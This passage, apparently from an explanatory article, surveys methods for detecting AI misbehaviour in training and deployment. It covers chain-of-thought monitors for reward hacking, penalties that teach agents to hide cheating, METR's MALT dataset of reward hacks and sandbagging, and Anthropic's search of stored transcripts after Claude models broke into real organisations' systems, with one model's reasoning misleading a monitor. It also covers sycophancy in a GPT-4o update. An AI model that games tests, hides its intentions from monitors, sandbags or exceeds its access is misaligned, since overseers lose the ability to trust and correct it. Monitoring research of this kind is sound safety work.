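Reading the chain of thought gains only five updates here, because a hack that spreads everywhere will move the curve even if the monitor misses a lot of it. A person would also find it soon. Once the hack is in 10% of episodes, someone who opens 20 at random has an 88% chance of seeing it. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where staff and the monitor detected the early exit at the same time. The monitor detected the skipped tests first, but Baker and colleagues don't think people would have taken much longer.

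The monitor was more useful for hacks that worked only on particular tasks. In some tasks, the tests checked so little that an empty placeholder could pass. In others, someone had forgotten to remove a compiled copy of the reference solution, and the agent decompiled it and copied the code. The agent also altered libraries that the tests relied on and wrote code that read the expected answers from the test files. When several such attempts coincided, they produced smaller spikes in the share of transcripts the monitor flagged.

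A hack confined to one task may not show up in the overall curve. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks with 100 attempts each, an agent that cheats in every attempt at one task raises the overall flagged share by less than 0.01 percentage points. But if the developer counts the flags for each task, that task will have about 95 and a typical task will have one.

In either case, a person then checks GPT-4o's reports on a few of the flagged transcripts against the agent's actions. If the hack is real, the person fixes the environment, and the curve shows whether the fix worked.

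The curve covers only what the monitor can recognise. OpenAI's researchers had found few coding hacks that it missed, but they had not looked systematically. They also found that chain-of-thought monitors were worse at catching simpler tricks, such as special formatting or phrases that raise a reward model's score. An agent can learn these tricks without reasoning about them.

The method also works better for some questions than for others. The researchers asked a model to flag signs that the agent knew it was in training. This monitor flagged a few hundred episodes over the whole run, mostly in error. Its first version flagged episodes in which the agent merely referred to itself as ChatGPT.

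### What to do with a flag

A developer can do three things with a flagged episode:

- Report it. A person investigates, and the training algorithm never learns of the flag.
- Drop it, which researchers call screening. The algorithm ignores the episode, so the hack earns nothing but also costs nothing.
- Penalise it. The software lowers the reward, and the algorithm makes whatever the agent did less likely.

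Penalties are tempting because they need no human labour and act on every flag immediately. Baker and colleagues tested them on a less advanced agent in similar coding tasks. They deliberately left a loophole that let the agent edit the tests, though they had instructed it not to. A program could then undo the edits and run the original tests. If the solution passed only the edited tests, the agent had cheated.

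One agent trained normally. It cheated more and more, but stated its intentions so plainly that halfway through training GPT-4o caught nearly all of the cheating from the chain of thought alone. A second agent got its reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag its reasoning. This agent cheated less than the first and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o eventually caught almost none of it.

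An agent can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without triggering the monitor, and the algorithm reinforces both. The second agent did some of each.

Early in training, before the harm appeared, the penalised agent solved more tasks than the normally trained agent and cheated no more often. The researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, drawing up to 32 solutions from each agent until GPT-4o accepted one. About a quarter of the way through training, accepted solutions from the penalised agent began to contain many more cheats, while the rate for the normally trained agent stayed low. However, later checkpoints of the normally trained agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries.

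A developer could in principle apply the penalty and stop at the turning point, but the researchers could see that point only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating. In an ordinary run, the flagged share would fall to nearly zero, as it would if the agent had stopped cheating.

The monitor's task was harder in the experiment than it would be in real use, because GPT-4o saw only the agent's reasoning. A monitor that also read the agent's actions would have had a good chance of noticing edits to the tests. An agent may also have difficulty carrying out more complicated hacks without reasoning about them in writing. Even so, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought and be extremely cautious even with light pressure. A company that doesn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning can show them a summary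 written by another model. Baker and colleagues accept that leaving the reasoning alone may make the model slightly less capable or more expensive, and call this a "monitorability tax".

Reporting also puts some pressure on the agent, because if staff repair only the loopholes that the monitor finds, the agent can still earn reward from those the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect, and it should be much weaker than the effect of a penalty, since a repair removes the loophole from every episode, including those the monitor didn't flag.

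### Penalties and screening over many runs

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, looked for ways to use a monitor in training without ruining it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with loopholes:

| Environment | What the reward was meant to encourage | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solving programming problems | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
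| Medical chat | Agreeing with a doctor's answer | Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested |
| Biographies | Detailed, accurate paragraphs | Adding many false details |

The model answered without a chain of thought, so one monitor was a judge, a larger language model that read the answers, and the other was an activation probe. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, changing the order of the training data. They counted a run as hacked if the hacks outnumbered the correct answers or nearly all the answers became wrong.

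In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when the researchers simply penalised flagged answers, with either monitor. To test whether low accuracy was to blame, they simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that 90%, 70% or 50% were right. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

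A simulated monitor misses hacks at random, so every version of a hack is equally likely to escape detection, whereas a real monitor, like the Blocker in the Atari experiment, keeps missing the same kinds. The real monitor's recall falls as those kinds become more common, and a developer who tests it on a fixed set of examples before training won't see the drop.

Even with random mistakes, accuracy has to be high enough to make honesty pay. In the coding environment, passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and the standard penalty was 3. If a monitor is right with probability a, a successful hack earns an average of

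3.5 − 3a

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns

0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate monitor and the success rate of about 35% that Wong and colleagues observed when hacking broke out, the hack earns 0.8 and the honest attempt 1.25. With a 70% accurate monitor, the hack earns 1.4 and the honest attempt only 0.65. The honest attempt does better when

a > 1 − s/2

At a success rate of 35%, the monitor has to be more than 82.5% accurate. At 50%, an accuracy above 75% is enough.

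This helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, the model hacked in all ten runs on the hardest set of problems and in six of ten on the easiest. In those six runs, it started hacking about 70 training steps later on average than it did on the hardest set.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but also trained the model more strongly against the monitor. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. With probes, the model's internal state gradually changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. Screening prevented that change completely, though in some runs the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

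Four judges scored similarly before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B, the standard judge. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, accepting more false positives. They also used easier problems and switched to the stronger judge. They used the probe to screen answers instead of penalising them.

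| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design, change in hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

Three of the four improved designs worked well. The biography probe had 68% recall on its own training data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during the run. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The paper's later version reports only that some interventions returned hacking to its rate before training, and that none fully prevented it without affecting performance.

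Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. With the easy problems and no monitor, hacking never became widespread in four of ten runs, so a developer who tried a useless remedy once would have had a 40% chance of seeing it appear to work. Ten clean runs are better evidence, but a remedy that fails about a quarter of the time could still produce them. Few developers could repeat a large training run even ten times.

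### Keeping one monitor out of the reward

Both studies found that a monitor can lose much of its accuracy when a model trains against it. Baker and colleagues found this when they penalised reasoning, and Wong and colleagues when they penalised answers and internal states. The effect on task performance was less consistent. OpenAI's penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the one that trained normally, but Qwen3-4B trained with simple penalties performed much worse than a version trained without the loophole.

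OpenAI and Wong and colleagues give different advice mainly because they studied different things. OpenAI argues against penalising the chain of thought because it wants to preserve it as evidence. Wong and colleagues had no chain of thought to preserve, and asked which monitor and which kind of intervention do the least damage. A developer could follow both by penalising or screening based on actions alone, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and only reports to people.

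A monitor kept out of the reward is safer than one inside it, but it can still lose accuracy. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on answers from runs that had used one judge in training. The accuracy of the judge used in training had fallen by 43%, and that of the other three by 30–34%. They also cite research by Drori and colleagues in which training on outputs alone made the chain of thought less informative. A developer therefore still has to keep checking the monitor's recall.

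### Will models keep reasoning in readable text?

The 95% recall in OpenAI's run depended on the agent writing down what it intended. According to Baker and colleagues, a chain of thought can fail as evidence because it leaves out the relevant information or because it contains the information in a form the monitor can't understand. If any monitor can predict the behaviour from the text, the information must be there, but if every monitor fails, the developer can't tell which problem is to blame.

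Models write down their reasoning partly because they can do only a limited amount of computation in one step (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). For a hard problem, a model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. A model that can do more in each step needs to write less, and OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

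OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Both abilities make monitoring harder.

Models performed better without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress also lets models do more without a chain of thought. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that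 more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that models struggled to control it. But by December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. Their evidence is especially useful because it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before release.

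Architecture has been the most disputed cause. Hashim describes a September report in *The Information* that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, though perhaps less than a model without recurrent depth would.

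OpenAI, like Anthropic, also discovered that it had accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought by grading some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. A reviewer at Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

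A fall in the monitor's flag rate is therefore harder to interpret, because the agent may be hacking less or its reasoning may be revealing less of the hacking. A developer can check which is happening by regularly running tasks with a known loophole, like those in OpenAI's penalty experiment, where a program can detect cheating without reading the agent's reasoning. If the program keeps finding cheats but the monitor stops flagging them, the monitor's recall has fallen. This check works only for kinds of cheating that a program can recognise, and an agent's reasoning may be more revealing on simple test tasks than on real ones.

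Further training may also make the reasoning more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The method does put training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI advises against, but this pressure favours reasoning that reveals more.

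## Finding unknown kinds of failure in stored transcripts: METR's MALT dataset

OpenAI's monitor used a prompt that described the cheating to look for. Nobody can write such a prompt for a kind of failure they haven't thought of. But if a developer keeps the transcripts, people can search them later. They usually search for crude signs that something is odd, read the transcripts that contain them, and then describe the failure.

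METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, searched stored transcripts of its own tests for unknown kinds of failure. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models attempt 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR had begun using language models as monitors but had no collection of known failures to test them on. It mainly wanted examples of reward hacking and of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

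### Choosing what to read

One filter looked for anomalous scores. If legitimate solutions to a speed task take 40 to 60 milliseconds and one solution takes 0.05 milliseconds, someone should read that transcript, even if nobody knows how the agent did it. In one of METR's examples, an agent told to speed up a program altered the clock that the scoring software used, so its code seemed to run a thousand times faster.

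Because this filter does not depend on how the agent got its score, it can expose a trick nobody has seen before. But it finds only cheating that changes the score a lot, so it misses hacks that failed or produced a believable score. It can also miss an agent that ignored an instruction, like the one in MALT that wrote its own training examples after METR had forbidden hand-written ones. A normal score is also hard to determine for a task that few models have attempted.

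METR also searched for keywords, including "cheating", "exploit", "hack", "fast path", "patch" and "METR". This finds agents that wrote about what they were doing, regardless of their scores, but misses agents that used other words. A comment in the code that altered the clock called it a "performance trick", which contains none of the keywords METR lists. There is also less text to search when a model's developer hides the chain of thought. Programmers often use "patch" and "hack" innocently, so someone has to sort through many harmless matches.

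For some transcripts, METR used a language model as a classifier. This copes with unexpected wording, but it mostly finds what its prompt describes.

Of these methods, only manual reading makes it easy to notice something the reader wasn't looking for. METR's reviewers started with labels for reward hacking and sandbagging, then added labels for other behaviour they came across, including hardcoded answers, brute-force solutions and signs that a model knew it was in a test. Manual reading is laborious, though, and people reviewed 2,690 transcripts, about a quarter of the dataset.

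### What the search found, and what it probably left behind

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Reviewed, with a listed behaviour that arose unprompted | 171 |
| Reviewed, with a listed behaviour that METR had asked for | 1,505 |
| Reviewed and benign | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

Most of the 1,676 transcripts with a listed behaviour are therefore staged. METR found no severe sandbagging in its ordinary transcripts, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do things like sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model. Another model then edited the reasoning to remove any mention of these instructions. METR checked 100 transcripts and found no faulty edits, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%.

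Of the 171 unprompted cases, 98 involve reward hacking. (METR's summary gives 103 examples because five transcripts have two reward-hacking labels.) In another 32, the agent gave up early with plenty of resources left, which METR doesn't treat as proof of sandbagging.

Every transcript in the unreviewed group is labelled "benign", and METR estimates that 6% of these labels, or roughly 490, are wrong. Each wrong label is on a transcript containing a behaviour that the search missed. If the estimate is right, the 171 unprompted cases METR found are only about a quarter of the unprompted cases in the dataset, though many of the others may be minor.

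Even a perfect monitor would appear to have a 6% false-positive rate on this group, because its correct flags on the mislabelled transcripts would count as false positives. METR therefore tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

### How the monitors did

Each monitor read a transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated in every piece to restate the task. It then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. GPT-5 did best overall.

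| Best result | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 87% | 78% |
| Effect of hiding the agent's reasoning | Little difference | Clearly worse |

METR chose a false-positive rate of 5% because its staff could review about that many transcripts during an evaluation. At that rate, the flags in the reviewed set include 85 of the 98 reward hacks and about 51 false positives, so about 63% of flags are correct. If only one transcript in 100 contained a hack, about 15% of flags would be correct.

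Some of the misses were basic. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript with the altered clock a score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious hacks in its evaluation of GPT-5, which staff had found in other ways. The crude filters are therefore worth keeping even after a good monitor is available.

The monitors did worse when METR included transcripts with other kinds of bad behaviour. For example, a monitor looking for reward hacking often flagged an agent that had given up. Such flags count as errors in the test, but they are useful to someone searching for unknown failures.

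### Why these labels can flatter a monitor

A filter finds some failures more easily than others, and a monitor that relies on similar signs will also catch those failures more easily. Suppose 100 transcripts contain a hack, and the agent openly states its intention in half of them. A keyword search finds 45 of the transcripts with a stated intention and 5 of those without. A monitor catches 95% of the hacks with a stated intention and 40% of the others, so its true recall is 67.5%. Its recall would appear to be 89.5% if it were tested only on the 50 transcripts found by the keyword search.

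The problem is worse when one language model helped choose the examples and another is tested on them. Human review of every example doesn't solve it, because reviewers can remove harmless transcripts that a filter selected but can't add failures they never saw.

METR's published counts also show large differences between the reward hacks and the benign transcripts. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 reward hacks but only one of the 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts, 988 of which came from two Claude models. Visible reasoning separates the groups even better, because 53 of the hacks lack it and only two of the benign transcripts do. A rule that flagged every transcript without visible reasoning would have 54% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, even though it doesn't check for cheating.

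METR prompted its monitors and didn't train them on MALT, so they could not have learned this rule from the dataset. A classifier trained on MALT could easily learn it. One remedy would be to review the 293 presumed-benign transcripts from o3, which would take about 24 hours at five minutes each, and compare o3's hacks with those transcripts.

Two filters can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose an anomalous-score filter finds 60 failures, a keyword search finds 40, and 20 appear in both lists. The keyword search has found a third of the failures on the other list. If it finds a third of all failures, there are 120 in total:

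total ≈ (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

The two filters together found 80 failures, so about 40 remain undetected. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the filters work independently, and the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same failures, which seems likely here. Reading a random sample avoids that assumption. At METR's estimated error rate, 500 random transcripts from the presumed-benign group would contain about 30 overlooked cases.

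### Reading by group

Filters pick out individual transcripts. Clustering sorts similar transcripts into groups, so a person can survey the whole archive by reading a few hundred group names instead of a million transcripts.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Anthropic presented it as an alternative to tests that depend on knowing what to look for in advance. It works as follows:

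1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what the user wanted done.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It begins with k points as centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
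4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings, and a person browses them and investigates any that look odd.

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting by topic, but it doesn't show how well the method would find failures. If the question in the first step is about the topic, an agent that cheats while writing billing software will be grouped with other agents writing billing software. A developer looking for failures would do better to ask what the agent did that its instructions didn't call for.

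Clustering can reveal a pattern that no single transcript contains. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

Grouping transcripts can also reveal a monitor's systematic errors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A developer could use the same comparison to find the kinds of reward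 hack that a training monitor keeps missing.

In 2024, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Agent transcripts are usually much longer than chats, so each would cost more to process.

The method is poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one strange transcript doesn't form its own group and k-means will put it in the nearest one. The summary may also leave out the strange part. Stronger privacy protection makes rare events even harder to find. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's approach but adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single conversation has much effect on the results, which means the system is meant to hide one-off cases.

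### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts that month to find out whether Claude had done anything similar, which would be a much rarer event than a reward hack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six transcripts in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been trying to retrieve hidden information from fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection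 open. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, undetected for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January.

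Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The first scan's filter was better than a list of suspicious words because a model that attacks an outside system has to contact it, which usually leaves an address in the transcript however the model describes its actions. The four incidents involved only seven transcripts, so a random sample of 10 million would have had about a 14% chance of including one. But the scan depended on knowing to look for internet access, which Anthropic had learned from another company's disclosure.

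The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak support for its negative result. A search with a recall of only 47% would find all four incidents one time in 20, and the people who designed this search already knew about all of them.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chain of thought had helped GPT-4o detect reward hacks. The search of 481 million transcripts, which was separate from the monitor tested here, did find the Mythos 5 incident.

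Human readers were also too ready to accept the model's account. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times.

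These transcripts had gone unread for months partly because, for most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also looked for milder versions of the same reasoning in training. It used language models to flag episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it, and to group the flagged episodes. For Mythos 5, the largest group (42.1% of flagged episodes) contained arguments that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The reasoning closest to that in the Mythos 5 incident, that the environment wasn't real, was only the sixth-largest group, at 0.5%.

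## Gradual changes in behaviour: the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Searching stored transcripts works best when a single transcript shows the failure. A model that starts praising its users a little more may never produce an answer that anyone would flag, because each compliment is harmless by itself. People can see the change only by comparing many answers from the new and old versions.

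In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison likened it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

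OpenAI makes such an update by training a pretrained model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. They included changes to how the model used memory, fresher data and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

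A toy calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores flattering answers 2 points lower than plain ones on average, and user feedback scores them 6 points higher. With 20% of the weight on user feedback, flattering answers score 0.4 points lower overall, so training discourages flattery. Suppose two changes each add 4 percentage points to that weight. With either change alone, flattering answers still score 0.08 points lower, so testing each change separately finds nothing wrong. With both changes, the weight rises to 28%, flattering answers score 0.24 points higher, and training makes them more common.

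OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, or any measurement of how sycophantic the model had become. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed compared with the other changes.

### Why the tests looked good

The update went through four kinds of review before launch:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
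|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported problem |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users preferred the new version | Users seemed to like it |

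None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings in training. Favourable results therefore couldn't show whether the model pleased people by being more useful or by flattering them. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same misleading result.

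The testers who noticed something had no measurements to set against the favourable results. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that users liked because a few experts had a vague sense that something was off. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

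### The rollback and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

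The fault was therefore detected about three days after the rollout began, and most users had a better version within five days. The response was this fast only because a very large number of people were testing the model without having agreed to. The same fault could have lasted much longer in a model used by a few hundred people inside a company.

OpenAI then changed its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
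- Sycophancy tests become part of the review.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first rule deals most directly with what went wrong, since the testers' doubts had reached the people making the decision. But testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a good model, and a company can't hold back every update that somebody dislikes. A sensible response to such a doubt is to turn it into something staff can count.

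### Running the same prompts at every checkpoint

To track a trend, a developer writes a fixed set of prompts that could elicit the trait. For sycophancy, these might be conversations in which the user proposes a bad business plan or confidently states a wrong fact. The model answers them at every checkpoint with the same settings, a grader marks each answer as sycophantic or not, and the developer plots the share of sycophantic answers. OpenAI's curve of hacking rates worked similarly, but it used whatever tasks the agent was training on. With fixed prompts, a change in the curve can't come from a change in the tasks.

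The number of answers needed depends on how small a change matters. If the rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed at each checkpoint is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the power).

| Change in the rate | Answers per checkpoint |
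|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 280 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.1% | about 163,000 |

A few hundred answers from each version could therefore have shown whether the testers' unease about GPT-4o was justified, if the change was as large as users' reactions suggest. Smaller changes take many more answers to detect, roughly four times as many each time the difference halves.

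The grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its error rates stay constant. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises from 1.79% to 2.58%. The rise is still detectable, but detecting it takes about 5,400 answers instead of the 2,300 needed with a perfect grader. If the developer replaces the grader halfway through, the measured rate may jump for that reason alone, so the new grader should also mark the stored answers from earlier checkpoints.

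### Adding up small rises

As in the earlier COVID example, comparing each checkpoint with the one before can miss a slow change. A fixed limit has to be well above the baseline to avoid false alarms, so a slow rise can stay below it for a long time. The cumulative-sum rule, which engineers also use to monitor factories, keeps a running total S of how far the rate has exceeded its baseline:

S = max(0, previous S + rate − baseline − slack)

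The slack allows for ordinary variation. When the rate is near its baseline, the slack pulls S back towards zero. When the rate stays high, S grows, and the developer gets an alert once S reaches a chosen level.

Suppose the baseline is 1%, the slack is 0.5 points and the alarm level is 2 points. The rate then rises slowly:

| Checkpoint | Rate | Rate minus baseline and slack | S |
|---|---|---|---|
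| 1 | 1.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The rule raises an alarm at the fifth checkpoint. An alert with a fixed limit of 3% never triggers, even though the rate more than doubles.

The right alarm level depends on the number of answers per checkpoint. With 200, this rule would produce a false alarm roughly once every 80 to 90 checkpoints in a healthy run. With 2,300, false alarms would be so rare that the developer could halve the level to 1 point and get the alarm one checkpoint earlier. The slack can also hide a small increase. If the rate settles at 1.4%, S never stays above zero for long, so the developer may never learn that the trait has become 40% more common.

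These methods are designed to detect gradual change. Comparing two models on the same prompts would be enough to detect the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found between models of different sizes.

### The growing use of "goblin"

In April 2025, OpenAI proposed, as one remedy, letting users choose among several default personalities. Training for such a feature led to another unwanted trend, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces over several model versions.

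After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's metaphors and asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

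GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. This time staff looked at which conversations the words came from. The "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. An average across all responses would have hidden most of this concentration.

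Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

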